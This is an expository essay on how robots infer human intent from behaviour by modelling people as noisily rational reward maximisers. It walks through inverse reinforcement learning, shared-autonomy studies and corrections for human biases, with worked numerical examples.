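# Inferring human intent from behaviour, and the limits of reward functions as models of people in human-robot interaction

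## How a reward function serves as a model of a person

In robotics, intent inference means working out from a person's behaviour what they are trying to do. Engineers need it wherever machines and people share space. A car approaching a crossing has to start braking before a pedestrian enters the road, so it must predict what the pedestrian will do. The problem is more acute for robots that touch people. Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, reviewed work on humanoid robots that carry loads with a human partner or help patients stand up. They warned that when the two partners' intents differ, the pair works less efficiently and can lose physical stability.

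One widely used way to make the forecast comes from economics and control theory. The designer assumes that a person acts to maximise a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, and the machine estimates that function from the person's behaviour. A designer can use this model without believing that pedestrians have such numbers in their heads. With it, a computer can predict which movements a want makes likely and infer which wants might explain a movement.

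### From rewards to probabilities

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where a person stands and whether a car is coming. An *action* is something the person can do there. A *policy* is a rule that says how likely each action is in each state. The reward scores the present moment only, and people look further ahead than that, so the model also needs the value of an action, written Q. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

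Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state s, s′ is the state that follows action a, and V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from s′ onward. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. In what follows, Q is calculated assuming that the person acts as well as possible after the first action.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) calculates Q for a person who walks across a room to a known spot while a small drone flies nearby. The reward is minus the distance walked, with no discounting, so Q for a step is minus the sum of the step's length and the straight-line distance left after it. If the spot is ten metres away, a one-metre step towards it has a Q of −10 and a one-metre step away from it has a Q of −12. Standing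 still also has a Q of −10, because this reward depends on distance and not time. Whether hesitation is evidence of anything therefore depends on what the designer put into the reward.

A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest Q. Real people do not, and a model that gave every other action a probability of zero would break down at the first stumble. The usual remedy is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

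P(action) ∝ exp(βQ)

To turn this into probabilities, the machine computes exp(βQ) for every available action and divides each result by their sum. The number β (beta) sets how closely behaviour follows the reward. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the reward. As β goes to infinity, the probability that the person picks the best action approaches 1. When two actions differ in value by 1, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 and about 20 times as likely at β = 3. Only the product βQ enters the formula, so doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, and a value of β can be interpreted only if the scale of the rewards is known.

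β is usually interpreted as the person's rationality, though Fisac and colleagues prefer to interpret it as confidence in the model. A third interpretation is based on effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a derivation by Ortega and Braun in which the formula is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent among its actions and has limited energy, set by β, to find out which are rewarding. This derivation gives the formula some theoretical support, but its record in practice is probably more important. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists earlier studies in which the formula predicted human actions well or let a machine learn accurately from human demonstrations.

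To get from an action back to an intent, the machine applies Bayes' rule:

P(intent | action) ∝ P(action | intent) × P(intent)

The last factor is the prior, the probability the machine assigned to each intent before observing any behaviour. The factor before the prior comes from the noisily rational formula, which uses a separate set of Q values for each intent.

### A person at the kerb

Take an invented case. A person stands at a kerb beside a bus stop, and an approaching car's software allows for two intents, to cross the road or to wait for a bus. At each moment the person can step off or stand. The designer has assigned these values of Q:

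| Intent | Step off | Stand |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the road | 0 | −1 |
| Wait for a bus | −2 | 0 |

A person who wants to cross the road loses a little reward by standing around, and a person who wants to catch the bus loses more by walking into the road. Before any behaviour is observed, the two goals are equally likely.

The person stands for one moment. At β = 1, a person who meant to cross would have stood with probability 0.27, and a person who meant to take the bus with probability 0.88. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "cross" falls from 0.5 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.88), or about 0.23. At β = 3, the probabilities of standing are 0.05 and nearly 1, and "cross" falls to about 0.05. At β = 0, "cross" would stay at 0.5, since the actions of a person who acts at random reveal nothing about intent. The inference from the same observation therefore depends on β, which nobody can observe directly.

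The prior also affects the result. Away from any bus stop, the designer might give "cross" a prior probability of 0.9. With β = 1, seeing the person stand for one moment would then lower that probability to 0.73.

Now suppose the person wants to cross but is waiting for a gap in the traffic. Neither row of the table describes this person. They will stand for as long as the cars keep coming, and each further moment counts as more evidence that they are waiting for the bus. With even priors and β = 3, two moments of standing lower the probability of "cross" to about 0.002 and the forecast chance of a step in the next moment to about 0.005. The forecast is then dangerously wrong when a gap opens and the person walks, and a higher β makes the error worse.

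Ordinary pedestrians wait like this. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) separates the intention to cross, an unobservable state of mind, from the act of crossing, which a camera can record. Someone who wants to reach a shop across the street still wants to while looking for a safe gap in traffic. In PIE, a collection of street video filmed from a moving car, human viewers judged that 1,285 pedestrians intended to cross, and 499 pedestrians were seen crossing in front of the car. The difference is not a count of people who gave up, because the viewers were guessing at intentions and were asked about crossing the street at all, regardless of where the car was. Still, a system will often be wrong if it assumes that a pedestrian who has not stepped into the road does not want to cross.

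*PSI* (2021), which describes another traffic video dataset, distinguishes two kinds of intention. A general plan to cross the road helps with planning a route but need not show in immediate behaviour, whereas a present intention determines whether the person stops or goes. A person waiting for a gap in traffic plans to cross but, for now, intends to stand still.

The designer can fix this within the formula by adding traffic to the description of the state, so that whenever a car is close, standing has the higher Q even for someone who wants to cross. Standing would then hardly distinguish the two intents, and the belief would rightly stay near its prior. But someone has to think of this fix beforehand, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the listed hypotheses. If the true one is missing, the probability goes to whichever of the others fits the behaviour least badly.

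### Inferring the reward itself

In the kerb example, a designer wrote both reward functions by hand and the machine chose between them. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches a whole space of reward functions for those that would explain the observed behaviour. It is called inverse because it reverses reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts with a reward and learns how to act.

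*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea of inferring rewards from behaviour to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control, which set out to recover an objective from optimal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) brought the problem into machine learning and also assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Later methods relax that assumption, but they all need a model of how a reward leads to actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes inferring a reward as inverting this behavioural model, and an error in the model carries over into the inferred reward.

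A robot that learns a person's reward function, rather than copying the person's actions, can choose what to do in situations where it never saw the person act. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. If the robot copies the expert's turns, it has no turn to copy at a junction the expert never visited. If it learns that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through unfamiliar streets.

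The Bayesian form extends the kerb calculation from two intents to all the reward functions under consideration. For a set of observations D, each pairing a state sᵢ with the action aᵢ that the person took there,

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

where P(R) is the prior on the reward function R and each factor in the product comes from the noisily rational formula. Multiplying the factors assumes that the person's policy stays the same throughout and does not depend on what they did earlier, which is the assumption that went wrong for the pedestrian waiting for a gap. The answer is a spread of probability over many rewards. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a spread because typical observations cannot settle on one reward function, a difficulty that later authors turned into proofs. The prior can carry ordinary knowledge, for instance that in a journey most places matter little and a few, the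 destinations, matter a great deal.

In tests on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The observed agents were simulated and only mildly imperfect, so the result offers little evidence about people. The approach is still in use. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the same distribution with a newer technique, and also picks the starting situation from which another demonstration would reduce the uncertainty most.

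Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attach probabilities to whole paths where the Bayesian form attaches them to single actions:

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path))

Here f(path) lists the features of a path, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ lists the weight the reward gives each one. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the paths it predicts have, on average, the same features as the paths people took. Many distributions over paths would meet that condition. The method takes the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no path over another beyond what matching the features requires.

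The two forms can give different probabilities even when they share a reward. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin along the same road. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. The action formula splits the probability evenly at the first junction, then splits the shared road's half evenly where its two routes separate. Those two routes get 25 per cent each, and the third gets 50 per cent.

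Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on real drivers. They recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and fitted a single set of weights to all of them. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The action-based model reached 77.3 per cent, and a model that predicted the fastest route reached 72.4 per cent. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route model came from learning a reward, and using the maximum-entropy formula instead of the action-based one added only 1.5 points. The researchers gave every model in this comparison the destination, so the figures measure how well a reward captured the drivers' route preferences, not how well it could predict where they were going.

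### Predicting, helping and overriding

A machine can put an inferred reward to three uses, and they demand different things of it.

Prediction is the least demanding use of a reward function. Fisac and colleagues' drone uses the noisily rational formula to calculate the probabilities of where the walker will be over the next few moments, then plans a flight that keeps the chance of a collision below 1 per cent. The reward function can be quite wrong about what the walker wants as long as it leads to correct predictions of their movements. The drone can also quickly check its forecast against the walker's next step.

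To help a person, a robot needs a reward function that correctly represents what they want, including in situations where nobody has yet watched them choose. Helping also differs from imitation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described a robot that watches someone get up, wash their face and fetch a coffee. If the robot infers a reward and naively pursues it as its own, it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. A helpful robot would have the coffee ready while the person is still washing. Hadfield-Menell studies such cases as "assistance games", in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at first. He also noted that standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as if nobody were watching, but people who know that a robot is learning from them may well change their behaviour to make their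 goals clearer.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that if a helper is unsure of the reward and must commit to one policy, it loses least on average by planning for the mean of the rewards it considers possible. The theorem does not cover the option of asking the person, which is often available to a robot in a kitchen but not to a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour.

Overriding a person means acting against what they are doing at that moment, as when an automatic system takes the controls from a pilot. The machine learned the reward by treating actions as evidence of what the person wants, but to override them it must treat an action as a mistake. If β is high, almost anything the person does looks intended. Lowering β makes it easier to allow for mistakes, but it also makes actions weaker evidence of what the person wants, so the machine has less basis for overriding them. An override usually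 needs other evidence to justify it, for example that the pilot has stopped responding or that the pedestrian has not seen the car. It is also hard to check afterwards, because the machine has prevented the behaviour that would have shown whether the override was needed.

Researchers disagree about the reward model partly because they have different uses in mind. Defenders hold that a person has one reward function, which a machine can learn from behaviour and apply in new situations. Others keep the reward function but reject the noisily rational account of choice, and want the machine to model the biases and limits that affect how people act on what they want. A more cautious group accepts the model as it stands but would have the machine rely on it only while it explains what the person is doing. Critics of the fixed reward function would replace it with goals, plans and social norms that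 change with the situation. A fifth group would stop inferring rewards and build machines that predict or help people by other means.

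## The case for one reward function per person

Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a modest defence of reward models in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). Any system that learns from data needs a bias that determines how it generalises to cases it has not observed. He described inverse reinforcement learning as behaviour modelling with a particular bias, which is to assume that the person is trying to accomplish a goal or satisfy a set of preferences. The case for this view therefore depends on how well that bias predicts people's behaviour in new situations.

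### Why a reward carries over to new places

In a maze on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, a person can stay put or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares. To write down the person's policy directly, a designer needs a probability for each of the nine actions in each of the 153 squares. The nine probabilities in a square sum to 1, so only eight are free, and the full table has up to 1,224 free numbers. A reward model of someone heading for a fixed spot needs only the spot and a value of β, from which a computer can calculate the probabilities.

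If a gap opens in one of the walls, the table becomes wrong for every square whose shortest route now goes through the gap, and someone would have to watch the person again to correct it. A machine with the reward model can recalculate the route, because the spot has not moved. But it needs a map of the maze and has to assume that the person knows the maze too.

The argument depends on the reward function being short. Any sequence of actions maximises some reward function, such as one that gives a point for each action the person took and nothing for any other. But that function is as long as the behaviour it describes and can't predict what the person will do in a new place. The argument therefore relies on the empirical hypothesis that short reward functions, built from features such as distance and effort, closely approximate what people do. The Pittsburgh taxi study gives this some support,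 since a single set of weights for 25 drivers predicted new trips fairly well, though in the same city.

Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the same case in her slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, with a picture of the space of all policies. The policies that people follow are one region of that space. Most policies outside it describe nobody, such as a walker who turns left on every third step wherever they are. A machine that treats people as "black-box policies" needs data to rule those out, whereas one that assumes intent starts with the policies that are noisily rational for some reward and only has to learn the reward.

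This matters most when data are scarce. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) point out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that earlier probabilistic programs for recognising goals either had the link between goals and actions built in or estimated it from a large set of observed actions. A general principle of rational action can supply that link in situations nobody has recorded. The advantage shrinks as data accumulate, and predictors trained on very large datasets may not need the principle. The bias can also cause errors that more data will not fix, if people's real policies lie outside the region the machine searches.

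### People read each other this way

The three researchers were studying people, not robots. They proposed that people work out what others want by running a model of planning backwards, from actions to goals. Their version of the model uses the noisily rational formula and Bayes' rule.

In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze of the size described above. The letters A, B and C marked possible destinations, and a wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The researchers told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. They stopped the animation partway and asked how likely each destination was. Across 99 animations, they varied the wall, the position of C, the dot's path and the stopping point.

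Participants took into account the routes the dot could have taken but didn't. When the wall was solid, a dot going round it could have been heading for A or B, and participants rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went round, they rated B less likely, presumably because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. The first gave the dot a single fixed goal, the second let the goal change along the way, and the third allowed for an intermediate goal before the final one. The fourth was a simple rule that the dot's goal is whatever it has most recently moved towards. The changing-goal model fitted best, with β at 2 and a probability of 0.25 that the goal changes after any given step. The result supports the idea that observers assume efficient planning, but it is awkward for accounts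 that rely on a fixed goal, because observers seem to allow for a change of goal at every step.

The same researchers had already used such a model in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) to predict how an agent would act when its surroundings changed. The habit also starts early. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which infants aged six to 12 months expected even a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal. By the age of five, children assume that people plan their actions to gain as much as they can, according to earlier work summarised by Liu and Spelke (2016), who leave open whether infants start from that assumption.

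Models match observers' judgements less closely in harder cases. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) found that a full inverse-planning model matched people's guesses less well as the task grew more complex, while a version that allowed for a bias about the predictability of plans continued to match them. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) compared models on 16 test cases. The model that best matched human judgements overall, with a correlation of 0.87, allowed for agents that plan badly as well as agents that slip in carrying out a plan. Where the agent had only slipped, the ordinary noisily rational model did slightly better.

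All of these experiments measure what observers believe. The experimenters themselves drew the dots' paths in the 2009 mazes, so the ratings cannot show that real people move that way. The experiments give only indirect support. People constantly have to predict each other, and it would be surprising if they all relied on an assumption that usually failed.

### Many kinds of evidence about one reward

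People also reveal what they want by pushing a robot's arm aside, choosing between two plans or hitting the off switch. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these as evidence about a single reward function.

Their recipe has two ingredients. The first is the set of options from which the person chose, which the robot may have to guess. The second is a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into something the robot would do. The robot needs this translation because its reward function scores robot behaviour and has no score for a button press or a sentence. The noisily rational formula then gives

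P(choice | R) ∝ exp(β · R(what the robot does under that choice))

| What the person does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two plans | The two plans | The plan itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path they could have shown | The path itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
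| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying where it is, or finishing its path |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and its owner switches it off. The robot considers two reward functions, with values invented for this example. Both give 1 for reaching the far side of the room and 0 for standing still, but one also subtracts 3 for crossing the rug. If the owner minds the robot crossing the rug, carrying on is worth −2, and at β = 1 the owner would switch the robot off with probability 0.88. If the owner does not mind, carrying on is worth 1 and the probability is 0.27. If the robot starts from even odds, being switched off raises its belief that the owner minds to 0.77.

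The next day the robot offers its owner a choice between crossing the rug and a detour that lowers the reward by 0.5. The owner picks the detour, and the belief rises to 0.89. The robot has combined an emergency stop and an answer to a question into one estimate, which it can use in any room with a rug.

The calculation is only as accurate as its assumptions. If the owner stopped the robot because the phone rang, the robot still attributes the stop to the rug. The formula also treats doing nothing as mild approval, which makes sense only if the owner was watching. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can be wrong about which options a person had when it doesn't observe them, and that with a bad enough model of the person it may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

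When the robot has several pieces of evidence, it multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of behaviour. It can use the same mathematics to choose which kind of feedback to ask for next. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons later. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* describes a study of mixed feedback in which participants taught a physical robot arm to carry a toy and a box past fragile objects, both through a screen and by moving the arm with their hands. By multiplying the probabilities, the robot assumes that a person's demonstrations, answers and interventions all reflect the same reward.

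### Sharing control of a robot arm

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, used goal inference to help people while they were steering. Participants moved a robot arm with two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block or a cup, and the software did not know which one they wanted. It treated each joystick movement as a noisily rational step towards one of the objects, using the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and others had also applied to pedestrians. It then chose the arm movement a with the lowest expected cost:

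Q(a) = Σ P(g) · Q_g(a)

Here P(g) is the current probability that the person wants object g, and Q_g(a) is the remaining cost if they do, so lower is better. When all three objects lie ahead, moving forward helps with any of them, so the arm can start moving before the software has identified which one the person wants. The software updated P(g) from the joystick input alone. If it had also used the arm's motion, each assisted move towards the most likely object would have counted as more evidence for that object.

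The comparison system picked the most likely object and gave more help as its confidence grew. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, grasped each object once with each system. They were faster with the system that weighed all the objects (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). But they leaned toward the single-goal system when rating their preference, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the single-goal system) to 7 (the other). With ten people, that preference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had expected the opposite. Participants did feel significantly more in control with the single-goal system, and one complained that the faster system seemed to have a mind of its own.

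Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, added a harder task, in which people used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food. They recruited 23 participants, analysed 22, and also tested unaided steering and full automation. The system that weighed all the bites was faster than both unaided steering and the single-goal system (p < 0.001 for both), and its users picked up the bite they wanted more often. The single-goal system was not significantly faster than unaided steering. It took 29.4 seconds on average before its confidence in a goal was high enough for it to start helping. By then the user had already done the hard part, turning the fork to face down. This time people ranked the system that weighed all the bites above the single-goal system. Full automation was the fastest of all, but it chose the bite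 itself, and one participant objected that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

These studies show that even a crude, hand-written cost function can be useful for helping people. They do not show that it predicts people better than another model would, because both systems in the grasping study used the same goal predictor. People's preferences are harder to reconcile with the view, since participants in that study reached their object sooner but, if anything, liked the experience less. The arm's cost function already included a penalty for departing from the joystick command, but that penalty evidently did not capture what they disliked.

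A defender can add a term for the feeling of control to the reward function, and Javdani and colleagues suggest changing the cost function to avoid whatever annoys users. But people seemed to welcome the extra help once the task was hard, so the new term would also have to depend on difficulty. Each such addition makes the reward function less compact, and compactness was the reason for using one.

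### What its holders are committed to

The generalisation argument requires a person's reward to stay the same when their surroundings change. A reward learned from someone's walks around an office should predict their walk through a railway station without refitting. If it fails, a defender of the single reward function can add the missing context to the state, as with the traffic at the kerb. But if the defender can identify that context only after the prediction fails, the reward is describing each new observation rather than predicting it.

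Reward-rational choice requires a person's different kinds of behaviour to reflect the same reward function. A reward inferred from their demonstrations should also predict which of two plans they pick and when they switch the robot off, provided the demonstrations contain enough information to distinguish that reward from other candidates.

Modelling a person with one reward function requires that their departures from the best action be mostly noise. In the 2018 interview, Hadfield-Menell advised underestimating rather than overestimating how rational people are, because a machine that assumes too much rationality can behave quite badly. Lowering β, the parameter for how rational the machine assumes people are, protects against random slips, but it doesn't capture the direction of a mistake that people make every time.

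For assisted control, Javdani and colleagues took the user's goal as fixed and further assumed that users steer as if no help were coming. But in the grasping study, some of those who liked the more active system let the arm do most of the task and nudged it only to correct its choice of object.

The designer's list of what people care about also has to be complete enough, so keeping it compact can be dangerous. In work with Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell studied a machine that wrongly assumes a person cares about only a few things. Such a machine becomes overconfident about what the person wants and disobeys them more often than it should.

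## The case for keeping the reward and correcting the account of how people choose

No value of β describes a mistake with a consistent direction, such as that of a person who misjudges a device's brakes and stops too late every time. One response is to go on assuming that people have fairly stable aims and to blame the planner, the process by which a person turns those aims into actions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write the relation as

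policy = d(reward)

where d is the planner. The noisily rational formula is only one candidate for d, and with a different d, the same behaviour points to a different reward.

A better planner would be especially useful to a machine that may have to override someone. If the planner describes a particular mistake, the machine can discount the actions that mistake affects and still rely on the rest, whereas lowering β makes every action weaker evidence.

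### False beliefs about how a device responds

Suppose someone playing a video game fires a spacecraft's engine too late and crashes. A machine that assumes the player knows the physics must either put the crash down to noise or conclude that the player doesn't much mind crashing. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, proposed that such a player may be acting almost perfectly for a world with different physics. Their method calculates the value of each action under the physics the person believes in, T̂, instead of the real physics:

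Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. People first carry out tasks whose reward the experimenter already knows, and the algorithm adjusts T̂ to maximise the probability of their actions under the noisily rational formula. It then keeps T̂ fixed and uses it to infer what the person wants in a new task.

The method depends on those known rewards. With data from only one task, the algorithm could explain any behaviour by assuming the person expected every button to take them straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the behaviour in all of them. In a simulation where the user had the buttons mixed up, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the reward, but the new method recovered it accurately. An algorithm that estimated rewards and beliefs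 at the same time did much worse than the new method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a craft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. Their actions fitted a slower version of the game better than the real one, as if they underestimated gravity. The researchers used the slower version to work out where a player expected each button press to take the craft, and their software chose the real command that came closest to taking it there. The software did not need to know the landing site. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, and the order varied. With the help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). When asked whether the game carried out their intended actions, they rated it 2.75 out of 7 without the help and 5.25 with it.

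In the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, people felt less in control when the software did more. The Lunar Lander players felt more in control with the software's help, perhaps because it left the destination to them and changed only how the craft got there. But the Lunar Lander study doesn't establish that false beliefs caused the crashes. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity.

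### Attitudes to risk

People can also depart from the model when they know the odds exactly. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) give the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, yet people tend to take the $100. If the reward is money, no β can reproduce this preference, because the noisily rational formula never makes the worse option more likely than the better one. The closest it gets is an even split, at β = 0.

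Their correction comes from cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. In it, people value each extra dollar of a gain a little less than the one before, mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and distort probabilities. For this choice, the certain $100 is worth v(100) and the gamble is worth w(0.8) · v(130), where v turns money into subjective value and w turns a probability into the weight a person gives it. With the estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, v(x) is x to the power 0.88 and w(0.8) is about 0.61, so the certain $100 is worth 57.5 and the gamble 44.0.

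Most of that gap comes from the probabilities. With the true figure of 0.8 in place of 0.61, the gamble would score 58.0, slightly higher than the alternative. A designer could predict this choice correctly by keeping the true probabilities and curving the reward more sharply, but that reward would wrongly predict that the same people never buy lottery tickets.

Kwon and colleagues found that their risk-aware model predicted people's choices more accurately than the noisily rational one in user studies of a driving decision and a cup-stacking task shared with a robot. When the robot planned with the risk-aware model, the collaboration was also safer and more efficient. It is less clear how well the model would predict pedestrians, who have to estimate the odds of crossing a gap in traffic safely as well as weigh them.

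### The options a person was choosing between

The noisily rational formula divides probability among a list of options, so its predictions depend on how the designer draws up the list. Suppose a person can walk past a pillar on either side, and the software represents the left side by nine slightly different paths and the right side by one. If all ten paths are equally good, the formula gives the left side a probability of 90 per cent, even though people don't think of the nine left-hand paths as separate choices.

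Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each path's weight by its total similarity to the paths on the list, itself included:

P(path) ∝ exp(βR(path)) / Σ similarity(path, listed path)

If the nine left-hand paths count as identical to one another and entirely unlike the right-hand one, each keeps a ninth of its former weight, and the two sides have equal total weight.

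The correction also changes what a machine infers. Suppose the machine starts with even odds that the person has no preference or values the right side by 1 more, and then sees the person go right. At β = 1, the ordinary formula raises the probability of a preference to 0.70, because it treats going right as unlikely for someone with no preference. The corrected formula, which removes the effect of how the software divided up the floor, raises it only to 0.59. In a user study, Bobu and colleagues found that their model explained people's behaviour better than the ordinary formula. In small simulations where they knew the true reward, it also led to more accurate inferences.

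A robot's list of a person's options can also include some the person never had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets would infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. But a shopper who saw only one packet would have bought it whatever they thought of the packaging, so the purchase isn't evidence of their taste.

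Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on grids containing patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on their list, and a robot inferred a reward from it using a different list. In the table, regret is the reward the robot loses by using the wrong list instead of the right one, so a negative figure means the error helped.

| Did the person have the best route? | How the robot's list was wrong | Mean regret |
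|---|---|---|
| Yes | It left out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | It added routes the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | It added routes the person lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

Most of the errors did no harm, and the median regret was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In one such case, the person wanted to avoid both lava and delay but had only two routes to choose from, both poor, and took the slightly better one. Every alternative on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava. Against those alternatives, the choice made sense only if the person liked long walks and lava, so the robot inferred that they did.

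Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which is likely to include something worse than the person's choice and so prevent a complete reversal. This may help against the worst case, but it would not have helped in the supermarket, where the robot's mistake was listing a packet the shopper never saw. The researchers also drew most of their lists at random, so the simulations don't show how often real people and robots would disagree in each of these ways.

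### Setting β for each kind of feedback

Some apparent bias comes only from a badly chosen β. Designers often use one default value for everything a person does, although answering a question may be much easier than steering a robot. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* describes a way to measure β. The experimenter gives people a reward function to follow, collects their feedback, and picks the β that makes each kind of feedback most probable.

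The researchers tried this with seven people on a grid of coloured squares. For each of five reward functions, each person answered five comparisons and gave five demonstrations, with slippery controls to make the demonstrations hard. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Compared with a default of β = 1, the fitted values improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the robot could choose what to ask for, because a robot that overrates demonstrations asks for too many of them.

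The results support Hadfield-Menell's advice to underestimate people's rationality rather than overestimate it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option worth 1 less to them than the alternative. If the robot assumes β = 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 0.27 and remains a plausible explanation. If it assumes β = 10, the probability is about 0.00005, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. Setting β too low mainly makes the robot learn more slowly.

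These results also qualify the finding by Jeon and colleagues that demonstrations are the most informative feedback at the start. The finding holds for people who act fairly rationally. At low β, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even when β was the same for both. A person who demonstrates almost at random can take any of a huge number of uninformative paths, whereas a comparison offers only two, and the robot can choose an informative pair.

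In simulations, fitting β helped with only some systematic biases. It improved inference from short-sighted people and from people who care mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not from people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. For this last group, the best-fitting β changed from one reward function to another, so a value measured on one task was of little use on the next.

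### When a known bias helps

Chan and colleagues found that a perfectly rational person's wants are often harder to infer than those of someone who is irrational in some way. In one of their simulations, a walker moves on a small grid of slippery ice with a hole, a large reward and a small one. A far-sighted walker goes round the hole towards the large reward whether or not the small one is worth anything, so an observer learns nothing about the small reward from the route. A walker who looks only five steps ahead heads for the small reward if it is worth anything at all. An observer who knows that the walker is short-sighted can therefore tell from the route whether the small reward has any value.

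An observer who doesn't know that a person plans only a few steps ahead can badly misjudge what that person values. Suppose a walker goes to the nearer of two cafés. In this invented example, the far café is worth 4 to the walker, and the near one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. If the walker looks too few steps ahead to take the far café into account, they would have gone to the near one in either case, so the odds should stay even. But an observer who uses the noisily rational formula with β = 3 calculates that a person who valued the near café at 1 would go there about once in 8,000 times, and so concludes with a probability of 0.9998 that it is worth 4. If it is really worth 1, that estimate is further from the truth than the even odds the observer started with.

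Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. Assuming that a person with a systematic bias was noisily rational could give worse results than making no inference at all. The harm from this wrong assumption was also far greater than any difference in results between correctly modelled biases.

They measure how informative a planner is by the mutual information between the reward and the policy:

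I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the difference is how much knowing the full policy would reduce uncertainty about the reward. In a driving simulation, a driver wanted to merge between two cars and cared about speed to one of four degrees, so the initial uncertainty was 1.39. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way in all four cases, and watching it reduced the uncertainty by only 0.004. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead reduced it by 0.70, about half, because that driver went off the road to overtake when it cared enough about speed.

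In 20 randomly generated problems, some degree of every bias but one made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. The exception was a simplified form of loss aversion. It changes the perceived size of gains and losses but leaves their probabilities unchanged, so this result does not test the model that Kwon and colleagues used.

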